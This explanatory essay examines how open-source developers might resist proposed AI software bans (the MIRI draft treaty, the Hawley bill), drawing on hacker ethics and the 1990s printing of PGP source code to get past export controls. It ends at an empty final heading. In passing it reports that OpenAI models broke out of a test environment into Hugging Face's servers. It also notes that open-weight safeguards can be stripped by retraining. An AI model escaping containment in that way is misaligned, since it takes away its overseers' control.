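# How open-source developers would resist a ban on AI software, and whether their resistance would weaken it

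## What an AI software ban would forbid and what counts as resistance

An AI software ban is a law that forbids people to make, publish, possess or run specified artificial intelligence models, or the software for training them. No country has such a general ban. Some researchers want one because they fear that AI will escape human control. Some American politicians want a narrower ban to stop the United States and China from building AI together. Either ban would affect open-source developers, who publish software under licences that let anyone use, study, change and share the source code. Many of them work unpaid and in public, with collaborators abroad whom they have never met. Programmers have defied software laws before, most famously over encryption in the 1990s, and whether a ban could work would depend partly on how far they obeyed it.

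### Code, weights and copies

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers carry out. Much of the source code in AI is in training frameworks, free libraries such as PyTorch that handle the arithmetic of training for any model, whether a spam filter or a chatbot. Running a framework over a large body of data produces the model weights, often billions of numbers, which define how the model behaves (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Anyone who has the weights can run the model or retrain it. If anyone may download them, the model is open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* distinguishes this term from "open source" because many companies publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it.

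A company can switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published, because other people hold complete copies. Özcan and colleagues say such a release has "no undo button". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion weights, in a file of some 60 gigabytes that fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the weights can also strip a model's safeguards by retraining it on new data at little cost. Licences help only a little. Meta's terms forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for the Chinese military anyway. By mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 that generate text, and those copies would already be in circulation when any ban began.

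### Training, publishing, hosting, possessing

A ban can forbid training large models, publishing weights or research, hosting and commercial use, or private possession. Which of these it forbids determines whether it affects a few companies or many individuals.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the fullest plan for a limit on training. They belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) opens with their motive, the belief that a superhuman AI built with present methods will most likely bring catastrophe. Their draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ operations.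 Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance notice, techniques from an approved list, and written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, but nobody could put more than 10²³ further operations into a model that existed before the treaty. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team deliberately set these limits low because of basic uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous model takes.

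Two well-known open-weight models, both made by companies, exceed the threshold. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. The draft would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

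Hobbyists work far below that. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text, by the usual rule of thumb, so retraining a model of 70 billion weights on 100 million fragments takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a two-hundredth of the monitoring threshold. A smaller group might run into the 10²³ limit on older models. Sixteen H100s would reach it in about ten weeks, so a start-up or a well-funded collective could exceed it on hardware that the treaty lets them keep at home.

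A training limit would at first fall on companies, but that may change as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, which the same 16 chips could do in a week. Governments would then have to lower the limits towards what consumer computers can do, or stop the algorithms from improving.

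The draft takes the latter course, which is how it reaches individuals. Article 8 restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models and into methods for training one model across many scattered computers, the technique that volunteers without a data centre would most want. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The articles on training and research contain no separate rule against publishing the weights of a lawfully trained model. A law that forbade this would affect the companies that train large models and the many people who upload modified versions.

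The number of people a research ban would bind depends on whom one counts. Scher and colleagues put the researchers at leading AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. The enforcement plan relies on the low figures, since officials would get to know the researchers, interview them and track where they work. But a ban on publishing would bind everyone who might post an idea or a piece of code.

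The commentary addresses compliance only briefly, stating that "[m]ost researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". This is plausible for company staff but less obviously true of people who write software in their free time and would lose no salary by continuing. The commentary offers no evidence either way. It leaves penalties to each state but says they may need to be severe.

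Most people rely on a handful of firms to host their models, and an essay in Tech Policy Press argues that this makes a ban on dangerous open-weight models practical. Users have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The essay concedes that forbidden models would go underground but argues that this would help the ban by making them unattractive.

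Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes such bans and describes how little existing American powers can do about the model file itself. A company on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, cannot freely receive American goods, but Americans may still download the models it has published. Export rules mostly leave freely published software alone. The law on economic emergencies exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Both sides nonetheless place the leverage with the firms that provide access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. How much a hosting ban achieves probably depends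 on the size of the model. The largest models need rented servers, access to which a government can block, but a model like gpt-oss-120B runs on a single data-centre chip.

A ban on private possession would apply to everyone with a copy, and the police could enforce it only by searching people's computers. The MIRI draft does not propose one. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights that are already out. They also doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. But if a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running, they write, controls would have to cover running as well as training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models had not obviously reached the point where running them could speed up progress toward superintelligence. Less than a year later, as Stout recounts, OpenAI's models broke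 out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Those models were closed, but open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months, so pressure for a possession ban could grow.

### A ban by country of origin

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American markets with an open-weight model, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill's restrictions don't depend on compute. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would ban anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property from China or exporting either to China. The bill counts software as technology, and its definition of AI is broad enough to cover any program that uses computation to "make or aid decisions".

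Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export offences, anyone who wilfully broke the trade ban would face a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A free download has no price, so its maximum civil fine would presumably be $300,000.

Another chapter of the Hawley bill would bar Americans and permanent residents from intentionally doing AI research or development with a Chinese university, company or government body, or passing research information directly to or from China. Individuals would face penalties of up to $1 million and companies up to $100 million, and both would lose federal grants and contracts. The chapter sets no prison term, but it adds the offence to the list of crimes for which immigrants can face deportation. An American who maintains a free AI library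 and knowingly develops it with an engineer at a Chinese university would seem to commit an offence, even if all the work is public. Such collaboration is ordinary in open-source software, so the Hawley bill would reach individuals much sooner than the MIRI draft would.

The bill's effect on someone who merely downloads a Chinese model is less clear, because it does not define "importation" and leaves the details to the Commerce Department. According to an article in Just Security, the bill would ban importing all Chinese models, including open ones. The bill does not mention possession or use, so a copy already on an American disk when the ban began would apparently remain legal.

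As of July 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracker of science legislation showed no cosponsors for the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* and no action since its introduction. No government has taken up the MIRI draft, which itself acknowledges that the political will is missing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Washington and Beijing had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. By October, however, the United States had chosen narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026) was still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

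All evidence about how developers would react to a general ban comes by analogy from laws against other software, AI bills that failed, and laws that put milder duties on programmers. These analogies are limited because nobody argued that a forbidden encryption program might kill everyone on Earth, and developers who came to believe this of an AI model might behave quite differently.

### Five responses

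Developers who dislike a ban have more choices than to obey it or break it.

- Campaigning means trying to prevent, change or repeal the law by lawful means: open letters, lobbying, votes, lawsuits.
- Lawful circumvention means achieving what the law was meant to prevent by a route that it leaves open. Under the Hawley bill, people could download every Chinese model they wanted during the 180 days before the import ban began.
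- Withdrawal means giving up the activity or taking it elsewhere. A maintainer might close a project, block users from the country with the ban, or emigrate.
- Civil disobedience means breaking the law openly, as a protest. A developer might post forbidden weights under her own name and announce that she has done so.
- Evasion means breaking the law in secret, to avoid its effects and not to protest. Passing the same weights around a private group would be evasion.

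The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, committed as a political act and usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who commit it appeal to their fellow citizens' sense of justice, and they show respect for law in general by accepting the legal consequences. Rawls excluded people who break a law only to bring a test case, because civil disobedients would keep opposing the law even if the courts upheld it. A programmer who publishes code so that a judge can rule on it, and who means to abide by the ruling, is therefore campaigning rather than committing civil disobedience. Someone who uploads weights under a false name is harder to place. The upload is public and may be a protest, but the uploader is trying to avoid the legal consequences. Philosophers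 dispute several of Rawls's conditions, including the requirement to accept those consequences.

The distinction matters because the government learns who objects and why from a campaign or an open breach, whereas evasion may spread much further without anyone noticing. Officials who count downloads cannot tell protesters from people who simply wanted the model.

Whether any of this weakens a ban depends partly on the ban's legitimacy, which can be perceived or normative. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a law or authority deserves obedience, apart from any fear of punishment. Researchers can measure it with surveys or infer it from behaviour. Normative legitimacy is a law or authority's actual right to obedience, whatever people believe, so surveys can't establish it. A ban can have either kind without the other. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a ban on training it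 might deserve obedience even from programmers who think the danger is imaginary and the law is an outrage. A popular ban might have no good claim to obedience if, for instance, its real purpose were to protect a few American companies from free competitors.

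## Why many open-source developers object to bans on software, and why some would not

Many open-source developers would probably object to a ban on AI software because of older beliefs about who may control software, which have little to do with AI. A journalist and two programmers put these beliefs into words between 1984 and 1993. The beliefs differ in how much lawbreaking they justify. Some developers, however, dislike AI so much that they might welcome a ban.

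### Sharing, privacy and distrust of authority

In the late 1950s, a circle of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) taught themselves to program on the TX-0, an early computer that almost anyone could walk up to and use. They called themselves hackers, by which they meant enthusiasts rather than people who break into computers. In *Hackers*, the journalist Steven Levy (1984) summarized their attitudes as a "hacker ethic", which began with the rule that access to computers should be "unlimited and total". Another rule was that all information should be free. Levy explains that this was practical, because the hackers kept their programs in a drawer beside the machine so that anyone could improve the best version instead of writing it again. They also distrusted bureaucrats, who they thought hid behind arbitrary rules and treated curiosity as a threat.

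Some of them also broke rules. When the model railway club that many belonged to needed electronic parts, a few members took them from MIT's stores after dark. They were scrupulously honest in other matters and didn't think of this as stealing, a view Levy calls "a willful blindness". They presumably risked a reprimand at worst, so their example is weak evidence of what people would do if they faced prison.

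The ethic was Levy's summary of what a small group believed. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman points out in *Coding Freedom* (2013) that, by Levy's account, the MIT hackers never debated these rules or issued a manifesto. Later programmers learned the ethic from Levy's book. One of them, Seth Schoen, read it as a teenager and felt he belonged in it. He later worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

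Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's AI laboratory, treated the habit of sharing software as a moral duty. By the early 1980s companies were selling software under licences that forbade buyers to pass it on. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) wrote that the Golden Rule required him to share any program he liked with other people who liked it. Buyers had to choose "between friendship and obeying the law", he wrote, and many naturally chose friendship. But people who believed in law were uneasy with either choice, so he set out to write a complete operating system, GNU, that everyone could lawfully copy. He resigned from MIT so that it would have no legal excuse to stop him from giving GNU away.

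Stallman avoided choosing between friendship and the law by writing free replacements for proprietary programs. This was legal because copyright protects a particular program but lets anyone write another that does the same job. A ban on AI software could rule this out. A limit on training compute, for instance, would forbid the free replacement along with the original, so Stallman's followers would face the choice again. The Golden Rule would give them less guidance, though. Stallman could assume that copying a text editor hurt nobody except perhaps its seller. Someone who shares a model that could help a stranger build a weapon also has to consider the people the weapon might kill, who would presumably prefer that the model not be shared.

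Eric Hughes worried less about staying within the law. He helped found the cypherpunks, a group of programmers and mathematicians who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) told the rest of the world, "We don't much care if you don't approve of the software we write." He considered encryption a private act and therefore none of the government's business. He also thought bans on it were futile, since nobody can destroy software that has spread widely and a country's laws apply only within its borders. By then, the encryption program PGP had spread abroad despite American export rules.

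Developers still argue this way about AI. A 2026 blog post, tombedor.dev's *Arguments against open source AI are very bad*, calls attempts to squash open-source AI "noise". Hughes's practical claim holds for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, but it is much weaker for models that don't yet exist, because someone has to pay for the training and a large data centre is hard to hide. His moral claim is limited too, because training a model on thousands of chips and releasing it to the world is not a private act, even if running one on one's own laptop plausibly is.

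### How programmers came to call code speech

Coleman began her fieldwork in San Francisco in 2000. She went to user-group meetings and hacker conferences, interned at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and spent much of her time online with the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that more than a thousand volunteers maintain. She collected about 70 life histories, more than 50 of them in person and the rest by email or chat. She first published her findings on law in the article *Code Is Speech* (2009).

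Coleman found that the idea in that title had almost never appeared in print before the early 1990s, although her subjects treated it as obvious. In 1991 the programmer Peter Salin argued that programs were writings and so unsuitable for patents, and lawsuits over encryption then gave the idea some legal backing. It spread most widely after two prosecutions. In 2000 Norwegian authorities indicted Jon Johansen, a teenager who had released a program for unlocking DVDs. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian who had written a program for unlocking e-books and who faced up to 25 years in prison. About fifty programmers marched through San Francisco for Sklyarov with signs such as "Coding Is Not a Crime", although most of them normally avoided protests.

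The cases also turned programmers into amateur lawyers who dissected testimony on mailing lists and argued over precedents. Coleman thinks this came easily to them because law and code both consist of exact rules that a missing comma or semicolon can ruin. A developer who has learned to see source code as speech will see a ban on publishing it as censorship, which is a more serious charge than bad economic policy. It's less clear that the same developer would see model weights as speech, since no person wrote them and nobody can read them as text.

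Legal skill made these developers careful as well as defiant. To join Debian, applicants had to explain which clauses of a sample licence broke the project's rules on software freedom. Other members checked the licence of every package before Debian distributed it, since a mistake could have led to a lawsuit. When a licence was unsuitable, they often asked the program's author for a better one. Such developers would probably read an AI ban closely for gaps before considering breaking it.

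Open-source developers might also decline to take a collective position on AI. In 2003 a Debian member suggested that the project officially take part in the World Social Forum, a gathering of left-wing activists. Others objected fiercely, and one replied that free software was the only belief all members were sure to share. This suggests that Debian would fight a ban that covered its own code but might ignore one that affected only large models.

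Coleman warns against treating hackers as one group with one ethic. When she told three developers about a speech by Kevin Mitnick, who had gone to prison for breaking into computers, one insisted that Mitnick was a "cracker", their word for someone who hacks for illegal ends, and not a hacker. Her account covers roughly 1998 to 2005 and mostly North Americans and Europeans. It explains well how committed developers reason about law, but she did not try to count how many would break the law.

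### The same beliefs applied to AI in 2026

In July 2026, after reports that the American government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, opposed the idea in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. It argued mainly on economic grounds that start-ups would lose models they can inspect, modify and run on their own machines, and would have to pay a few closed companies instead. It also argued that Americans would lose the chance to examine models that everyone else would go on using. The statement cites an estimate that companies would have to spend nearly $9 trillion to rebuild the open-source software they now get free. That estimate covers all such software, from operating systems to web servers, so it is little help in judging the cost of losing some Chinese models. The organisation accepted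 that developers should take more care over how they release AI and asked for testing and labelling, but it did not call on anyone to disobey.

Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free program for running websites, would go further towards accepting a ban. In *Responsibility follows control*, he places himself firmly "in the open-weights camp" and would let people publish weights by default. He wants separate duties for those who train models, host them, build products with them and use them, much as the law has separate rules for carmakers, drivers and bars. But he accepts that nobody can recall published weights, and he would let a government block a release on two conditions. The model would have to make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would have to meaningfully reduce that danger rather than shift access to another country or channel.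 In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

The weak point of this test is its condition about effectiveness. If enough developers are ready to copy a blocked model, blocking it achieves little, and Buytaert would oppose the ban. Even people who would never break the law themselves could therefore oppose it because they expect others to break it. A government could answer that a leak to a few thousand determined people is still much less dangerous than a public download.

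In his one-page manifesto *Opensource AI Must Win*, Ahmad Osman (2026) warns that people who can only rent AI from a few companies will lose their "operational freedom". He argues that they must be able to study, repair, preserve and run it "without asking permission". He shares the desire of Levy's hackers for direct access to the machine and Stallman's desire not to depend on any supplier. He doesn't discuss what to do about dangerous models.

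Other programmers raised many objections when a user called Yogthos shared the manifesto on Lobsters, a discussion site for developers. The sharpest was that open-source AI does not exist. On this view, downloadable models are "opaque blobs" that rich companies hand out, and nobody without a fortune can inspect how they were made or rebuild them, so running one at home only deepens the user's dependence. Others answered that several models, among them OLMo and Lucie-7B, come with their training data and code, and that few people could rebuild the Linux kernel from scratch either. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) share some of the critics' worry in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. They want publicly funded AI to supplement open source, because only a few organisations can pay for computing power, training and oversight.

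This dispute matters for predicting resistance because the duty to defend free software applies to weights only if weights are free software. A developer who regards them as a corporate product has little reason to risk anything for them. Nationality may also weaken the appeal. Osman's statement that "America should not fall behind" annoyed a reader in a discussion that Yσɠƚԋσʂ started on another forum.

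### Developers who dislike AI

Some critics on Lobsters rejected all generative AI, open or closed. One called it a "resource-hungry copyright-infringing hallucination machine" and said taking it away from big companies would solve only one of its problems. A defender replied that a small model running at home uses less electricity in a day of coding than a gaming computer does in a couple of hours.

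Several open-source projects have acted on such objections. In April 2024 the developers of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, poor quality and ethical concerns. A month later the developers of NetBSD, another free operating system, told contributors to treat AI-generated code as tainted and to get written approval before adding any. The developers of QEMU, software that lets one computer imitate another, began declining AI-written code in 2025 because contributors could not certify that they had the right to submit it. Many people who run small websites block the crawlers that gather training data, which can send a site millions of requests a day.

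These rules show that some volunteers already choose to work without AI tools and would lose little if a ban took them away. But the rules govern only what a project accepts, and don't show support for a criminal law. Maintainers who reject patches because their copyright status is uncertain, as at NetBSD and QEMU, also seem unlikely to host weights that a court has clearly forbidden.

People who dislike AI companies do not always support more state power. One Lobsters commenter disliked how companies train their models but had fought the expansion of copyright since the 1990s and did not want to strengthen it now, even against those companies. Another wanted a law that would do the opposite of a ban by forcing leading companies to publish their older models. Calls for an outright halt are rarer. In *Dependents of an AI-megacorp for our "facts"?*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one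 commenter demanded that investment in superintelligence research stop, which researchers at MIRI also want.

The underlying discontent is common among programmers in general. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 49,009 responses from 166 countries to its survey in May and June 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Of the respondents, 84% used AI tools in their work or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47.1% used them daily. Yet the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. Only 33% trusted the tools' accuracy in 2025, down from 43%.

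The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reported that 75.3% of the same respondents would still ask another person for help when they didn't trust an AI's answer, 61.7% when they had ethical or security concerns about code, and 61.3% when they wanted to understand their code fully. Early in 2026, Stack Overflow and OpenAI polled about 900 developers, of whom 64% used AI to learn, up from 37% in 2024, according to daily.dev's *Domain expertise still wanted*. Distrust was still the main obstacle to learning with AI, and Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users mentioned it.

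None of these figures measures support for a ban. Most people who distrust AI tools evidently keep using them, and someone who complains about a tool's mistakes may still be furious if the government takes it away. Our World in Data also cautions that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its annual survey, so the respondents may not represent developers worldwide, let alone open-source developers. Still, the surveys make it hard to believe that developers would unite against a ban.

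### Who would run a legal risk

Developers may oppose a ban out of principle, professional identity or commercial interest, and many have more than one motive. Buytaert argues from conviction, but he also co-founded Acquia, which sells services for Drupal. When developers risk nothing by opposing a ban, an observer can hardly tell these motives apart. What developers have written and done suggests that the motives would probably lead to different behaviour once a ban carried prison terms.

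People who act on principle are the most likely to break the law openly, because a prosecution would let them make their case in public. They would need to believe that a model is speech or free software, that sharing it does no grave harm, and that they have no legal alternative left. Relatively few developers are likely to believe all of this about a powerful model. Opponents of AI also act on principle, and some might report violations.

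Professional identity is more likely to produce quiet disobedience. Coleman describes the deep pleasure hackers take in solving problems and their insistence on "productive freedom", meaning the ability to improve their skills and one another's work on their own terms. A programmer who works with a local model every day might keep it after a ban but tell nobody, since a conviction could end their career. Programmers' admiration for cleverness also favours legal workarounds, because finding a gap in a statute impresses other programmers and is much less risky than breaking the law. But programmers who pride themselves on understanding every line they write may see AI as an insult to the craft, and could obey a ban with some satisfaction.

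Companies with a commercial interest in open models are the loudest opponents before a law passes and would probably be the quickest to comply afterwards. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), companies warned that premature restrictions on open models could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They carefully distinguished ordinary ways of improving one model with another's output from "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate. A company with customers, government contracts and a legal department has little to gain from defying a ban, and it can move the work abroad instead. Its compliance would also limit volunteers who were willing to continue, since few could afford to train new models themselves.

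## How PGP's source code was printed to get around export controls

In the 1990s Americans could export a book of encryption source code, but the US government treated a floppy disk with the same code as a weapon. Supporters of the encryption program PGP therefore printed its source code in books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages back into computers. This took far more work than illegally copying the program abroad, which somebody had already done.

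### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, almost nobody but governments and armies used it, so the State Department kept it on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour. Exporting anything on the list required a licence. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that each licence had to name the product and the actual customer. A programmer who gives software away to strangers cannot name the customers. The department took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so had an interest in weak codes.

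Americans could use any encryption at home, but the export controls weakened what they could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to pay for two versions, so it sold the weak version to everyone. From 1992 the government quickly approved certain products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, which a personal computer of the time could crack in about a month. Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, judge that the controls were "remarkably effective" at keeping encryption rare, even inside the United States.

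Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in June 1991, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. The Senate was then considering a crime bill with a non-binding resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read people's messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a later lawsuit, he explains that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal to use. He gave PGP away so that it would spread widely and "inoculate the body politic". The resolution failed shortly afterwards.

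Zimmermann was thus responding to a ban that never came. If lawmakers debated an AI ban for months, developers would have the same reason to publish quickly.

PGP soon spread abroad, and the Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. In November 1994 customs officers questioned him at an airport near Washington and refused his repeated requests for a lawyer. The government closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason.

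Zimmermann's conduct only partly resembles civil disobedience. He published under his own name and for a political purpose, but he did not admit to breaking the export law or invite punishment. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he recalls that he had wanted the program to spread all over the world but couldn't say so during the investigation, because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. He also tried to protect others. When he thanked PGP's contributors in print in the mid-1990s, he left out Hal Finney because Finney lived within easy reach of American prosecutors.

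### A book and a floppy disk

The engineer Phil Karn showed that the export rules treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes many pages of source code. The department replied that it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and the department classed the disk as a "defense article".

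Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued. In March 1996 the federal judge Charles Richey ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the list. He also rejected Karn's free-speech claim, because he found that the regulation did not target the content of the code.

The department had a practical reason for treating the disk differently from the book. According to a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the department objected that the code on the disk was in separate files that were easy to compile (turn into a working program), while a reader of the book would have to type it in. The department was relying on that labour to keep the code from being useful abroad, but scanners would soon make much of the typing unnecessary.

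Zimmermann planned his own book with export controls in mind. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) told readers that they could scan the code, and predicted that the government would find it politically difficult to stop the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. His publisher, MIT Press, wanted permission from the State Department, or at least an answer. On 24 January 1995 it sent the department page proofs and a letter arguing that export controls did not cover the book. Prior, the editor in charge, recounts in *Declaration of Robert V. Prior* that he telephoned every week or two and in April asked the department to hurry, but the planned publication date in May passed without a reply. On 6 June the publisher shipped the book to customers in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. (Zimmermann's declaration dates publication to March, but Prior handled the orders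 and is probably right.) That day an official told Prior that the Commerce Department considered the book harmless. The official added informally that the NSA wanted to control it, but would not put this in writing. The State Department never replied, and the book sold out two printings.

In Germany, Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, had his students scan the book of PGP's source code. People outside the United States could already download PGP, but most of those copies had presumably been exported illegally, and Hortmann seems to have wanted a legal one. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, a message to other programmers, he explained that he was keeping the page images, the raw output of the text-recognition software and every intermediate file. With these he could prove that his code came from the book and "not from an illegal ftp", meaning an illegal download.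 He also held back the result until he was sure that German law let him publish it.

### The rule of December 1996

On 30 December 1996 the government moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), wrote Karn's distinction into the regulations. Printed source code could be exported without a licence, but the same code on a disk or the internet needed one. The bureau said it controlled encryption software because of what it does on a computer, not because of any ideas it might convey. It was still considering whether to control printed code that a scanner could read, and reserved the right to do so.

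The lawsuits may explain why officials exempted printed source code. In *Scanning the Source Code*, the EFF argues that the government expected to do worse in court if it went on censoring books and scientific papers. It says that "Judges understand books", while officials might still confuse a few judges about floppy disks. The EFF was helping to pay for one of the lawsuits, so it had an interest in this account, but the account fits what happened. Karn (1997) warned in a January 1997 mailing-list message that people who used the exemption too openly might goad the government into controlling print as well.

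### Twelve volumes for a scanner

In June 1997 Zimmermann's new company, PGP Inc., openly used printing to get around the export controls, publishing the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling about 6,000 pages. Hoffman (2020), who ran business development at the company, describes what happened in *The History of Code is Free Speech*. The company's lawyers reasoned that no government would prosecute a bookshop for selling a book abroad, so the company first placed copies in shops near San Francisco. When this proved too slow, Hoffman secretly packed a box of the books and gave it to a cypherpunk known as Lucky Green, who sent it overseas by FedEx. The Commerce Department called the company's lawyer in for questioning. He came back unsure of the outcome and told the programmers to take their computers home each night in case the FBI raided the office. Two weeks later an official told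 him that selling a book was legal.

The volunteers in Europe gave a different account. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran the international PGP website, said that he and other activists had bought the books and that Zimmermann and his company had "no part in this", according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Both accounts may be true of different copies. But the volunteers had reason to stress their independence, because the 1996 rule also restricted technical help with encryption abroad. The company's source-code licence was equally cautious, covering only code that came from the printed books and requiring foreigners who sent in improvements to declare that no employee had helped them.

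Reconstructing the program took more than 70 people over 1,000 hours, according to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). The organisers scanned the pages and gave each proofreader 100 of them. Lucky Green (1997) wrote in a call for volunteers that they had to be outside the United States but didn't need a scanner. The last and worst pages went to a hacker festival in the Netherlands in August 1997, where about 20 people at a time corrected them over two days and then uploaded the finished code. By then, an illegally exported copy had been on a Dutch server for weeks.

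Ordinary text recognition was not accurate enough. The software was designed for natural language and "corrected" code into words, so that "*bn" became "*ten". To help catch these errors, PGP Inc. printed a checksum for each line and another for each page. A checksum is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and it nearly always changes if a character in the text changes. After scanning, the volunteers' computers recalculated the checksums from the recognised text. If a line's new checksum differed from the printed one, a person compared that line with the page and fixed it. The page checksum caught some errors that the line checksums missed.

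The method still had weaknesses in 1997. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, the pseudonymous proofreader Antonomasia (1997) complains that nobody could tell from the page whether a gap was a tab or several spaces, although the checksum depended on the difference. Scanners also misread the checksums, so volunteers sometimes looked for errors in correct lines.

PGP Inc. fixed much of this for version 5.5 by printing tabs as small triangles and extra spaces as dots, and by supplying a better repair program. Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, a computer manager at Tilburg University, finished that version by themselves in roughly 100 hours over the Christmas holidays. Nijssen credited the speed to the new format and an automatic paper feeder, in an account that Camphausen (1998) passed on to other users in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*. The scanner took just under 30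 seconds a page. One compressed file filled 217 pages with what looked like gibberish. Nijssen rescanned every page that contained an error, which left 30 bad pages and then 6, which he corrected by hand.

Someone who has only the book also needs a way to get the repair program out of it. The EFF, which used PGP's tools to print its own designs for a code-breaking machine, describes a way to do this. The reader scans one page, which contains a short program, and corrects the scanned text by hand until the program runs. The reader then runs the program on the uncorrected scan of that same page, and it stops at each line whose checksum is wrong. Once the reader has fixed those lines, the program can check a second, more thorough program, which can check the rest of the book.

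### Which acts broke the law

The 1997 books got around the export controls lawfully. The rule exempted printed source code, so the company published its code as books, and the foreigners who typed it in had obtained it legally. MIT Press took a little more risk with the 1995 book, which it published without the ruling it had requested and after hearing that the NSA objected. But it had a precedent in *Applied Cryptography* and believed it was obeying the law. Publishing the books was a public and political act in both cases and made the controls look foolish, but it wasn't civil disobedience by Rawls's definition, which requires breaking the law.

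Whoever put PGP 5.0 on the Dutch server before the books had been scanned probably broke the law, and was practising evasion, at least if they hid their identity. Karn was campaigning, because he asked for permission and then went to court. C2Net, another American software company, hired programmers abroad so that the encryption never had to leave the United States, which was also lawful circumvention.

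Dozens of volunteers spent their free time getting legally what they could have downloaded illegally in minutes, which supports Coleman's picture of programmers who take legal detail seriously. But a single leaker had already made the controls on PGP 5.0 useless. A law-abiding majority is little help to a government that wants to keep software inside its borders, because it needs nearly everyone to obey.

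### Why the controls fell in 2000

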